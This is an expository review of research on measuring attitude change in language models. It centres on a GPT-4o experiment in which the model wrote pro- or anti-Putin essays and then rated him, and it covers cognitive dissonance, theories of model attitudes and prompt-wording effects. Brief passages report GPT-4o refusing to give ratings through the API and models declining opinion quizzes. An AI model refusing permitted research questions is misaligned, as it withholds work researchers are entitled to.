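# Measuring attitude change in language models within and across contexts

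## The essay experiment and how a language model is asked for its view

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns it learned from a vast amount of writing. Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT let people ask such a model for its opinions by typing a message. Psychologists have started to study these opinions, and to try to change them, with the methods they use on people. In a typical experiment, researchers ask or steer the model to write an *assigned essay* for one side of a question. They then ask it a *rating question*, usually with a numbered scale, and record the answer as its *stated rating*. If the ratings are higher after essays in favour and lower after essays against, something has changed, and research on attitude change in language models tries to work out what it is.

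Much of the argument relies on one 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Readers who don't know roughly how a model produces a rating could easily misread the results.

### How a chat model arrives at an answer

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which ordinary conversation does not change. The text available to the model at any moment is its *context window*, which includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and usually some instructions from the company that the user never sees. When someone sends a message, the software uses the weights and this text to calculate a probability for every word that could come next. It draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. (In practice, it stores intermediate results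 to save work, without changing the outcome.) A 600-word essay takes at least several hundred rounds, and from the second word on, the model's input includes what it has already written.

A model answers a rating question the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rating a politician from 1 to 7 has *answer probabilities* of 0.3 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.1 for "5". One conversation yields one draw, perhaps a 4. A hundred separate conversations yield roughly thirty 3s, sixty 4s and ten 5s, with an average of 3.8. No single answer is the model's view, so researchers have to ask many times. The spread of answers when no relevant essay is present is the *base rate*, and a rating that follows an essay means little without comparison to it. Adding a flattering essay about the politician to the context window might change the probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which would raise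 the average to 4.4 without changing the model's weights.

If a model's weights stay fixed, two answers to the same question can differ only because the context windows held different text or because random sampling picked different words. A new conversation starts with a *fresh context*, which contains none of the earlier text. The model therefore has no record of an essay it wrote five minutes ago in another conversation. A company can create exceptions by training the model further, which changes the weights, or by offering a memory feature, which saves notes from one conversation and puts them into the context window of later ones.

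A researcher might find two kinds of shift after an essay. An *in-context shift* is a difference from the base rate while the essay is still in the context window. A *lasting shift* is a difference that remains when the essay is no longer there.

### The human experiment behind it

The design comes from social psychology. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and giving pegs quarter turns, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it had been fun. Afterwards, a separate interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told nobody anything averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this by the conflict between what the students believed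 and what they had said. The students paid $20 could justify the lie by the money, but $1 was too little to justify it, so the students who received it reduced the conflict by coming to see the tasks as more enjoyable.

Later researchers mostly replaced the lie with an essay and the money with a degree of choice. Participants write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, either on instruction or after a reminder that they are free to refuse. The largest test of this version, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Those who had freely argued for the unwelcome policy ended up more favourable to it than those who had written about something neutral, by a Cohen's d of 0.26. (*Cohen's d* is the difference between two group means divided by their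 pooled standard deviation, so the gap was about a quarter of the ordinary spread among participants.) The reminder that they could refuse made no detectable difference, contrary to the theory's long-standing prediction. In the best data, then, people tend to move only a little toward what they have argued, though earlier pooled estimates were larger, at 0.51 and 0.81.

Many participants in the replication had also given their opinion at an earlier session. Since then, the group that freely argued for the policy had moved toward it by 1.00 points, and the neutral-essay group had moved toward it by 0.47. Comparing only the first group's opinions before and after the essay would have overstated the essay's effect by about a factor of two. A control group that writes about something else is therefore necessary.

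### Putin and the normal distribution

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the essay version of the experiment on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May, after a January preprint with a long supplement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates the model's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026, so nobody can now rerun the experiment on the website where it took place. Results for newer models appear below.

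In the first of the paper's two studies, two researchers ran 150 conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website between 14 and 20 October 2024, with the memory feature off. In 100 of them, the researchers used a cover story. They wrote that they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin is either a good or a bad leader. They told the model it could freely choose which, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. They asked for more pro-Putin essays in 50 of these conversations and more anti-Putin essays in the other 50. In the remaining 50 conversations, which served as controls and gave the base rate, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution. When GPT-4o refused, which was rare, they discarded the conversation and ran it again.

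The next message announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay. Four rating questions followed, on Putin's overall leadership, whether he is positive or negative for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. Each had seven labelled points, with 4 as neutral, and the model could also answer between points.

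To keep one rating from influencing the next, the researchers used ChatGPT's option to edit an earlier message. After the model answered the first question, they replaced that question with the second and had the model answer again. Editing a message starts a new branch of the conversation, which keeps everything before that message but drops the old question and its answer. Each of the 600 ratings therefore came from a context window that contained the request, the essay and the handover message, but none of the other ratings.

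Some of the precautions came from problems in a dozen pilot studies. The team had noticed that GPT-4o seemed to rate Putin lower in one account than in another, and guessed that OpenAI was serving different versions of the model or different hidden instructions. They therefore collected conversations in threes, one of each kind, always in the same account on the same day, so that any such difference would affect all the groups equally. ChatGPT's memory feature caused another problem. In one pilot, it saved a memory in every conversation of one control group and in none of the other. Neither group had written about Putin, yet they rated his leadership style at 2.52 and 2.94. The researchers had deleted each memory after the chat, and could only suppose that saving one had affected the answers that followed.

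Lehr and colleagues also considered using OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers, which would have let them automate the whole experiment. But when they piloted it, GPT-4o kept refusing to rate Putin in the control conversations. In the simplest version, it refused at least one question in 12 of the 20 conversations in one control group and in all 20 in another. They suspect that hidden instructions on the website made the model more compliant there. They may well be right, and if so, the context windows in the study contained text that neither they nor their readers have seen.

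### How far the ratings moved

The supplement gives the average ratings in scale points:

| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | After anti-Putin essay | After control essay | After pro-Putin essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.17 | 3.91 | 4.71 |
| Positive or negative for Russia | 2.44 | 3.03 | 4.57 |
| Economic effectiveness | 4.07 | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| Visionary or short-sighted | 4.44 | 5.05 | 5.16 |

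GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership just under neutral in the control conversations, most of the way to "slightly good" after writing an essay praising him, and near "slightly bad" after writing one criticising him. The largest change was in the average rating of his effect on Russia, which rose by about a point and a half after a pro-Putin essay, from below the midpoint to above it. Of the eight differences from control, only the 0.11-point rise in the vision rating after pro-Putin essays could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17).

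GPT-4o still rated Putin's economic policy and vision above the midpoint after writing 600 words on why he is a bad leader. For a second study, the team reused the prompts and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 judge what each resulting essay's writer thought of Putin's leadership. Claude put the pro-Putin writers at 6.55 and the anti-Putin writers at 1.19. GPT-4o's own leadership ratings in the first study, 4.71 and 3.17, were less than a third as far apart, so GPT-4o was not simply repeating the views in the essays.

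For the main analysis, the researchers combined the four questions into one score. They standardized each question (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation), combined the four results, and standardized again. A score of 0 is the average of all 150 conversations, which need not be a neutral opinion of Putin, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The means were 1.035 after pro-Putin essays, −1.033 after anti-Putin essays and −0.002 after control essays. Compared with the control essays, Cohen's d was 2.16 for the pro-Putin essays and 1.80 for the anti-Putin ones. GPT-4o sometimes gave a number that didn't match its words. For example, it might place Putin between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then write 3.5. The researchers scored both and averaged them, but this choice makes little difference, since the pro-Putin effect is 2.11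 from the words alone and 2.21 from the numbers alone. They collected these data before they registered their analysis plan, but report that they did not look at them until afterwards.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects large next to those in human experiments, and in units of d they are. But part of the gap comes from dividing by a smaller standard deviation, so scale points are the better guide to how much the ratings changed. In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, the counterattitudinal essay made a difference of 0.46 points, in groups with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.9. A pro-Putin essay moved GPT-4o's leadership rating by 0.8 points, with standard deviations of about 0.45. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but the change in points is less than twice as large, while d is seven times as large. GPT-4o's ratings vary much less because 150 conversations with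 it are repeated draws from one set of weights, or from a few if OpenAI really was serving several versions, whereas thousands of human participants bring different histories to a question about tuition fees.

Ratings of leaders other than Putin also moved in the direction of the essay. In a pilot with 20 conversations per group and a similar offer of choice, GPT-4o rated Xi Jinping's leadership at 5.28 after a control essay, 5.58 after a favourable one and 3.23 after an unfavourable one. In an even smaller pilot on the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the corresponding ratings were 4.00, 5.00 and 2.33.

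The shift in the ratings is therefore hard to doubt, but it is much less clear how to interpret it. In the experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, the students walked to another office and spoke to someone who did not know what they had been paid to say, so whatever moved their ratings had to be something they took with them. GPT-4o, by contrast, had the essay and the message asking for an essay of that kind in its context window each time it produced a rating. The study measured an in-context shift and did not look for a lasting one.

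Lehr and colleagues raise the simplest explanation themselves, calling it the "context window effect". A model that predicts the next word from the words before it will tend to follow favourable text with more favourable text. Interviewed for Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Steven Lehr agreed that this would explain why ratings rose after a positive essay. He and his colleagues base their case for something more humanlike on their second study, which varied how much choice the model had. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject that case in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. The first study cannot settle the matter, because whenever GPT-4o had written about Putin, the essay was still in its context.

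## What could count as a language model's attitude

Whether it matters that the essay was still there depends on what one takes an attitude to be. If GPT-4o's attitude to Putin is simply how it answers when someone asks, then the essays changed it. If it is something GPT-4o brings to every conversation, then Lehr and colleagues have given no evidence of a change. Researchers use "attitude", "opinion" and "belief" for at least four different things in a model, and an essay can affect only some of them. (Strictly, an attitude is an evaluation, such as approval or dislike, while a belief concerns what is true. Most work on models is about beliefs, but much of it carries over.)

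### Four candidates

Let x be the rating question, y the rating, and c all the other text in the context window. The model's weights determine p(y | x, c), the probability of each rating given the question and the other text.

One candidate is the *in-context answer distribution*, p(y | x, c) for one particular context c, such as a window with a specific pro-Putin essay in it. A researcher can estimate it by having the model answer repeatedly from the same point in the same conversation. Lehr and colleagues took one answer to each question per conversation, so they averaged over fifty different essays and can't give the distribution for any single essay.

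Another is the *fresh-context answer distribution*, p(y | x, ∅), where ∅ means no earlier conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both distributions to define a shift in stated belief as the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where c is whatever the model has read or discussed before answering. It defines a shift in behaviour in the same way, with an action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, in place of the answer. The two shifts can differ in size. After debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet had a shift rate of 24.9% in its stated beliefs and 40.0% in its actions.

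An attitude could also be a *cross-context pattern*, meaning the way the answers vary over many different contexts. If m(c) is the average rating in context c, then the total variance of the ratings splits into two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | c)] + Var(m(c))

The first part, within-context variance, comes from random sampling while the text stays the same. The second, between-context variance, comes from differences in the text. A model with a settled opinion of Putin would have little between-context variance, because its average rating would be nearly the same whether the earlier messages were about chess, Ukraine or the normal distribution.

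The leadership ratings in the Putin experiment (group means of 3.17, 3.91 and 4.71, standard deviations of about 0.45) show roughly how much a model's answers vary between and within contexts. If the three kinds of conversation were equally common, the variance between them would be about 0.40 and the variance within them about 0.20, so the kind of essay would account for two thirds of the total. The 0.20 includes differences between essays on the same side as well as random sampling. But few people ask for an essay on Putin just before asking for an opinion of him, and the share would presumably be much smaller in a more ordinary mix of conversations. Because the share depends on the mix, the pattern is hard to interpret unless a researcher says which contexts it covers.

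A model's own text can cause between-context variance even when nobody has asked it to take a side. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave two models a series of cases, such as the transcript of a game in which one player is secretly a werewolf. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning, for example about whether a certain player was the werewolf, and asked it for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variance in the answers to a given case came from which passage the model had written before answering.

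The remaining candidate is an *internal evaluative state*. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. To find such a state, they had models choose between two tasks at a time, used the choices to estimate a utility score for each task, and fitted a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The probe calculates w·a + b, where a is a list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant.

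Gilg and colleagues then apply three tests. The probe's output has to predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, it has to change when the model's preference changes, and adding w to the activations has to change what the model chooses. The last test is the most demanding, because a probe can easily pick up something that has no effect on the model's choice. When they added w to Gemma 3 27B's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task with a probability of about 0.99. Reversing the signs lowered that probability to about 0.01. Their probe measures preferences between tasks, so these results don't show whether the same state underlies a rating of a politician.

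Finding a representation in a model is also not enough to show that the model has an attitude. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even in minds that have beliefs, not every representation is a belief. After writing a pro-Putin essay, a model might represent the essay as favourable or the user as wanting a favourable answer, but neither representation is an evaluation of Putin.

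An essay can change the in-context answer distribution and the activations that a probe takes as input. It cannot change the fresh-context answer distribution, or the cross-context pattern over a fixed set of contexts, because the weights and the text in those contexts stay the same. To test whether the shift extends beyond one rating question, a researcher could choose a set of contexts that all contain the essay but differ in what follows it, and compare the answers with those from matching contexts without the essay.

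### Even a fresh context contains something

The symbol ∅ is slightly misleading. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer turns a model into a chatbot by putting a hidden prompt before the user's first message. The prompt sets the scene for a dialogue and describes the character whose lines the model will supply. GPT-4o almost certainly had such a prompt on the ChatGPT website. What researchers write as p(y | x, ∅) is therefore usually p(y | x, s), where s is a set of instructions that the company can change at any time.

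A model given no instructions is not neutral either. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a model trained only to continue text starts with no commitment to particular beliefs, and the context narrows down what the text's hypothetical author believes. Companies then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant. This training builds the assistant character into the weights, so Gilg and colleagues obtain it by leaving out any character description. Its rating of Putin is a sensible baseline because it is what most users would get, but training has already influenced that rating heavily.

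### Stored, constructed or a tendency to respond

Psychologists have long disagreed about what an attitude is in people. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, defines it as an association in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it. For example, cockroaches bring "yuck" to mind much as "bread" brings "butter". These associations vary in strength. A college basketball fan has strong ones for many teams and players, and seeing a name may call up the evaluation even if the fan is trying to do something else. Someone with no interest in the sport may have no stored evaluation of them.

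On this view, GPT-4o's attitude to Putin would be whatever association between Putin and good or bad its training left in the weights. An essay could not change that association, only how it shows up in an answer. Between-context variance is a rough counterpart to Fazio's notion of strength, since a strong association should produce much the same rating whatever else is in the context.

Other psychologists, including Timothy Wilson, Sara Hodges and Norbert Schwarz, think people construct attitudes when they need them, from whatever comes to mind at the time. Someone who has just been talking about a bad marriage, for example, may then report being less satisfied with life as a whole. People can still give stable answers on this view, because similar things may come to mind each time. Fazio quotes Schwarz and Bohner as calling attitudes "a hypothetical construct, invented by researchers to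 account for a body of phenomena". He objects that this view leads researchers to neglect how people learn from experience, since people could hardly benefit from their past likes and dislikes without keeping some record of them.

A language model may only be able to construct an attitude when asked for one. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. Unless the chatbot has somewhere to write an object down, it doesn't choose one at the start, but produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, GPT-4o need not have had a rating of Putin before somebody asked for one.

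But the construction draws on stored information. After control essays, GPT-4o rated Xi Jinping's leadership more than a point higher than Putin's, and that difference must come largely from what the weights contain about the two men. The most natural description is that a model stores many evaluative associations and combines them with the text in its context to produce a rating. Both theories then describe part of the process, and they differ over which part to call the attitude.

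Some philosophers, notably Eric Schwitzgebel, take beliefs and other attitudes to be dispositions. On this view, approving of someone means being inclined to act, speak and react in the ways typical of approval, and someone with only some of these inclinations approves only in part. Psychology has a similar tradition. Fazio quotes a 1954 definition by Green, on which one man has a less favourable attitude to labour organisations than another if his many statements and actions about them are consistently less favourable. Fazio dislikes this approach because it makes consistency part of the definition. When people's words and actions diverge, researchers would have to say that those people have no attitude, instead of asking why their attitude failed to guide them.

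For models, the approach has the advantage that researchers can observe behaviour without deciding what goes on inside. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a model's traits by its behavioural tendencies, including how they develop over an interaction. Smolin and Wilder go further and test whether the tendencies hang together. They asked nine models for 16 responses to each of several hundred cases. In a medical case, for example, a model had to give the probability that a patient has chronic kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets at various odds. They assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. The probability of a "yes" to decision j then follows

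logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A higher z always makes a "yes" more likely, while α_j and β_j allow each decision its own threshold and sharpness. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models were much less coherent.

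The same method would suit the Putin experiment. A researcher could ask for many varied judgements and decisions after each essay, and check whether a single number accounts for them all and changes with the essay. The existing data are compatible with this, since all four of GPT-4o's average ratings were lowest after the anti-Putin essays and highest after the pro-Putin ones. But four ratings on similar scales are limited evidence, and none of them is a decision.

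### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept every rating in the Putin experiment and still deny that it shows attitude change. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attitude is a standing property of its holder.
2. In this case the holder is the model, which is to say a fixed set of weights.
3. Writing an essay leaves the weights unchanged.
4. Therefore, writing the essay changed no attitude.

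The third premise holds. A company might later train a model on the conversation, but that would not affect ratings collected right after the essay.

The first premise agrees with common usage in psychology. BCcampus' textbook *Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion* defines an attitude as a "relatively enduring evaluation of something". Constructionists would reject the premise, because on their view an attitude need not exist before the question or outlast the answer. They can say that GPT-4o's attitude changed, but only in the sense that a survey respondent's attitude changes when the interviewer asks the questions in a different order. Most people would take a headline about a chatbot changing its mind to mean much more than that. Someone who takes attitudes to be dispositions can more easily accept the premise, since a disposition can persist without being permanent. If the essay changes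 how GPT-4o would respond to a wide range of questions for the rest of a long conversation, that may be enduring enough.

The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers argues against it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises his reasons. A model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) similarly argues that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and that it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. If so, the sceptic has shown only that no attitude changed in something that could not have had one.

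Chalmers proposes that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. The entity can change its quasi-attitude to Putin when it writes an essay, even though the model's weights stay the same. This change doesn't carry over to a new conversation, which has a new entity.

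Shanahan and colleagues regard the model, together with the software that samples words from it, as a simulator that can play a vast number of characters and has no beliefs or preferences of its own. A character can appear to have them if the model plays it convincingly. The hidden prompt gives only a brief sketch of the character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites, so an essay in praise of Putin might turn the character into someone who thinks better of him. On this view, the character holds the attitude, but only in the way that a fictional character like Hamlet is indecisive.

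Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make the stronger claim that a chatbot's character may really have mental states, because describing it in those terms predicts the conversation far more efficiently than any description of the hardware. Their main opponent is the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting character an illusion. One reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and Birch thinks only the transcript links them.

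Beckmann and Butlin think Birch underestimates the link. As a model processes each word, it stores intermediate results and uses them for every later word. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction after 101 words or word parts draws on 64,000 separate streams of these results from the earlier ones. If the conversation moves to another server, the new server normally has to rebuild the results from the transcript, but with the same weights they come out almost identical. This is a good answer to Birch's worry about data centres, but it also means that the text and the weights together determine everything the conversation carries forward, so there is nowhere else an attitude could be stored.

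Experiments can help determine how much an attitude belongs to the model and how much to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's responses from its other responses to the same case. In some tests, those other responses followed the same passage of reasoning, and in others they followed a different one. Predictions were generally better with the same passage, sometimes by a wide margin, but they were usually better than chance even with a different one. So conversations with the same model have much in common, but each also develops some features of its own. If the same is true of attitudes, the sceptic is right that the shared part stayed fixed but wrong to conclude that nothing else could change.

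### An actor in mid-scene

Suppose an actor is playing one of Putin's ministers, and someone interrupts the scene to ask what he thinks of Putin. He can answer as the minister or as himself. The two answers can differ because the actor had opinions before the play and will have them after it.

Keeling and Street describe a similar case, in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Her fellow player Callum can predict much of what she does from what the Queen wants, but he can predict more from what Roberta wants, because she sometimes drops the role to argue about the rules. There is therefore no need to credit the Queen with a mind of her own. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot is different because there is no player with a coherent psychology behind its character. Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that the model resembles an actor with a script. They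 conclude that "it is role-play all the way down" and compare the model to an improviser who settles on a part while performing.

If they are right, GPT-4o could not drop the role and speak for itself, and telling it not to base its answers on the essay could at most change its character from Putin's advocate back to the default assistant. The leadership ratings suggest that this change was large but incomplete. After pro-Putin essays, GPT-4o's average was still about 30 percent of the way from the control average to the rating that Claude 3.5 attributed to the writers of such essays. After anti-Putin essays, the figure was 27 percent. An actor whose own answers were still 30 percent of the way toward those of the minister he played might be tired or might have come to like Putin a little, and we could not tell which from the rating alone.

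### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook serves as his memory, and people believe things they remember even when they aren't thinking about them.

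An essay in a context window has some of the same features. The model has access to it at every word, while Otto only consults his notebook from time to time. If the notebook can be part of Otto's mind, perhaps the essay can be part of whatever holds the attitude in a conversation. The comparison is also a reason not to treat a fresh context as the only test that matters. Otto no longer knows where the museum is if he loses his notebook, but it doesn't follow that he never knew. Similarly, if a shift disappeared in a new conversation, that would show that the weights had not changed, but it would not settle what was believed or approved of in the earlier conversation.

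But Clark and Chalmers set further conditions, which the essay does not meet. Otto automatically trusts what he reads in his notebook, and it is there because he accepted it at some earlier time. GPT-4o's ratings moved less than a third of the way toward the essay, which falls well short of automatic trust. And the essay was there because a researcher had asked for more essays of that kind, not because GPT-4o had accepted what it said. It is more like a debating club speech that Otto has copied into his notebook and labelled as such. Rereading the speech might influence him, but nobody would take it as a record of his opinions. The essay is therefore a poor candidate for the attitude itself, though it can still cause one.

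### "I argued that because you asked"

After the pro-Putin essay, the user might ask the model why it defended Putin, and the model might reply that it did so because the user had asked. This is plainly a correct explanation of the essay. If a person said it, it would also be a reason not to infer their opinions from the essay. Fazio, following the psychologist Daryl Bem, allows that people may form an attitude by inferring it from their own behaviour, but only from behaviour they have freely chosen.

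However, the reply does not explain the rating. If the model's average rating is 4.7 in this conversation and would have been 3.9 without the essay, the in-context answer distribution has shifted, regardless of the motives stated in the reply. The reply could also affect later ratings, since it is now part of the context window, and a researcher would have to collect ratings with and without it to find out. Someone who takes attitudes to be dispositions would count the disavowal as one response among many, and one that fits badly with the higher rating. The case for a changed attitude would be weak if the model also made decisions unfavourable to Putin. If all its other responses and decisions had shifted in his favour, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the model had described its essay correctly but its attitude incompletely.

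## How the wording of the question affects the rating

The rating question is in the context window along with the essay, so its wording can also affect the answer. In the Putin experiment, GPT-4o read two more pieces of text between finishing its essay and giving a rating. In the first, the handover message, the researchers asked the model to "estimate" some of Putin's qualities, adding, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and asked for its "true perceptions" instead. In the second, the rating question, they used the wording "would you say", for example when asking how good a leader Putin is overall, and asked the model to answer from general knowledge.

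These phrases mean different things. An estimate is an attempt to get a quantity right, a true perception is a personal view, and an answer from general knowledge could be a summary of what other people have written. Someone who detests Putin might still estimate that his economic policies worked. Lehr and colleagues made all three requests at once, so we can't tell from the ratings which one GPT-4o was answering.

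Every group got the same message and the same questions, so wording alone cannot explain why the groups differed. Let m(w, e) be the average rating for wording w after essay e. The in-context shift after a pro-Putin essay is then

Δ(w) = m(w, pro) − m(w, control).

A wording that raises every rating by half a point leaves Δ unchanged, but one that makes the model rely more or less on the essay changes it. Most research on wording doesn't include an essay, so it measures how much m changes. Its results are a good reason to distrust any single figure for what GPT-4o "thinks" of Putin, but they are only indirect evidence about Δ.

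### Paraphrases

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models a popular online quiz of 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They asked for the model's opinion in ten slightly different ways and turned off random sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62, and a small Mistral model did so with 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It also scored about twice as far to the left when told to state its opinion as when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. The Putin handover message uses a word close to "perceives".

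Those models date from 2023, but later ones have the same problem to varying degrees. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. As a check, they reworded a sample twice. The most probable rating was the same in all three versions for only 50 to 75 percent of these dilemmas. However, each model's ranking of the dilemmas by how strongly it favoured one option over the other hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.87). Comparisons within one wording therefore seem more trustworthy than the ratings themselves, which is encouraging for experiments that compare groups.

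In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote policy statements without changing the meaning, for instance by making an active sentence passive, and drew 30 ratings for each version. In two Gemma 3 models, the ratings of two versions of a statement typically differed by 0.5 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points from random sampling. Grammar alone can therefore move a small model's rating about as far as a pro-Putin essay moved GPT-4o's leadership rating, which shifted by 0.8 points. GPT-4o may well be steadier, since the larger models in this study were less sensitive to the rewrites.

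But wording can affect GPT-4o's answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) put ten survey questions to GPT-4o and eleven other models, using 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. On six of the questions, rewording and resampling together made GPT-4o's answers vary more than the models' average answers varied from each other.

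Some changes to a prompt affect a model's answers much more than others. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often a model's answer matched its own most common answer across versions of a prompt. For opinion questions, the rate was 0.93 when they swapped in near-synonyms, 0.89 for paraphrases, 0.74 for changes in layout and 0.33 for changes in the order of the answer options. The last figure is so low that the scoring may be at fault. Even factual questions with a single right answer reached only 0.49, and a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent if the scoring followed the option's letter instead. But option order has affected answers in many other studies, and it could matter for the four Putin scales, which all ran from bad to good.

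The labels on a scale can also affect the rating. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models tended to choose "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and to avoid "rather important", regardless of what the labels meant. In the Putin scales, "somewhat" is the label for 2 and 6. If GPT-4o has a similar preference, the label might move some answers from 3 to 2 after an anti-Putin essay and from 5 to 6 after a pro-Putin essay, which would enlarge the shift in ratings.

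### Forced choice or free text

Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models and found that ten had pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76 percent of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Pressure did not work on every model. GPT-3.5 nearly always picked an option when the prompt added "or I will lose my job", while GPT-4 almost never did.

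Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. For 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model shifted from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The multiple-choice format may encourage agreement, or a request for an opinion piece may encourage criticism. The direction of the effect varies across other comparisons. *GYROval* (2026) lists one in which forced choices looked close to random after corrections for order and labels, one in which cultural differences grew when models could answer freely, and one in which the format made little difference.

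A researcher can also ignore the written answer and use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, usually as the first word of its reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 414 opinion questions by comparing the option letter with the highest first-word probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13 percent for the largest. Many mismatches were refusals. A model about to write "I cannot answer that" still assigns some probability to "A", "B" and "C", so the method picks one of them anyway. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-word method picked "C" about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, although its written answers were more evenly spread.

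Answer probabilities now closely match written answers in some newer models, but not all. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95 to 99 percent of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58 percent. Researchers who use answer probabilities should therefore check them against written answers from the same model.

Refusals can also distort the shift. In the pilot through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o refused mainly in the control conversations, which had no essay about Putin. Dropping the refusals would have meant comparing nearly all the conversations with an essay to a few unusual control conversations. Forcing the model to answer would fill the gaps, but with ratings it would not otherwise have given.

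### When the words and the number disagree

The Putin ratings combined words and numbers, which sometimes disagreed. For example, GPT-4o once called Putin "slightly to somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but gave the number 3.5. Lehr and colleagues had not foreseen this problem, so their registered plan had no rule for it. Two coders recorded the words separately only if GPT-4o had used the scale's exact labels and these clearly contradicted the number. If it wrote that Putin "leans" toward somewhat bad and gave a 3, they kept the 3.

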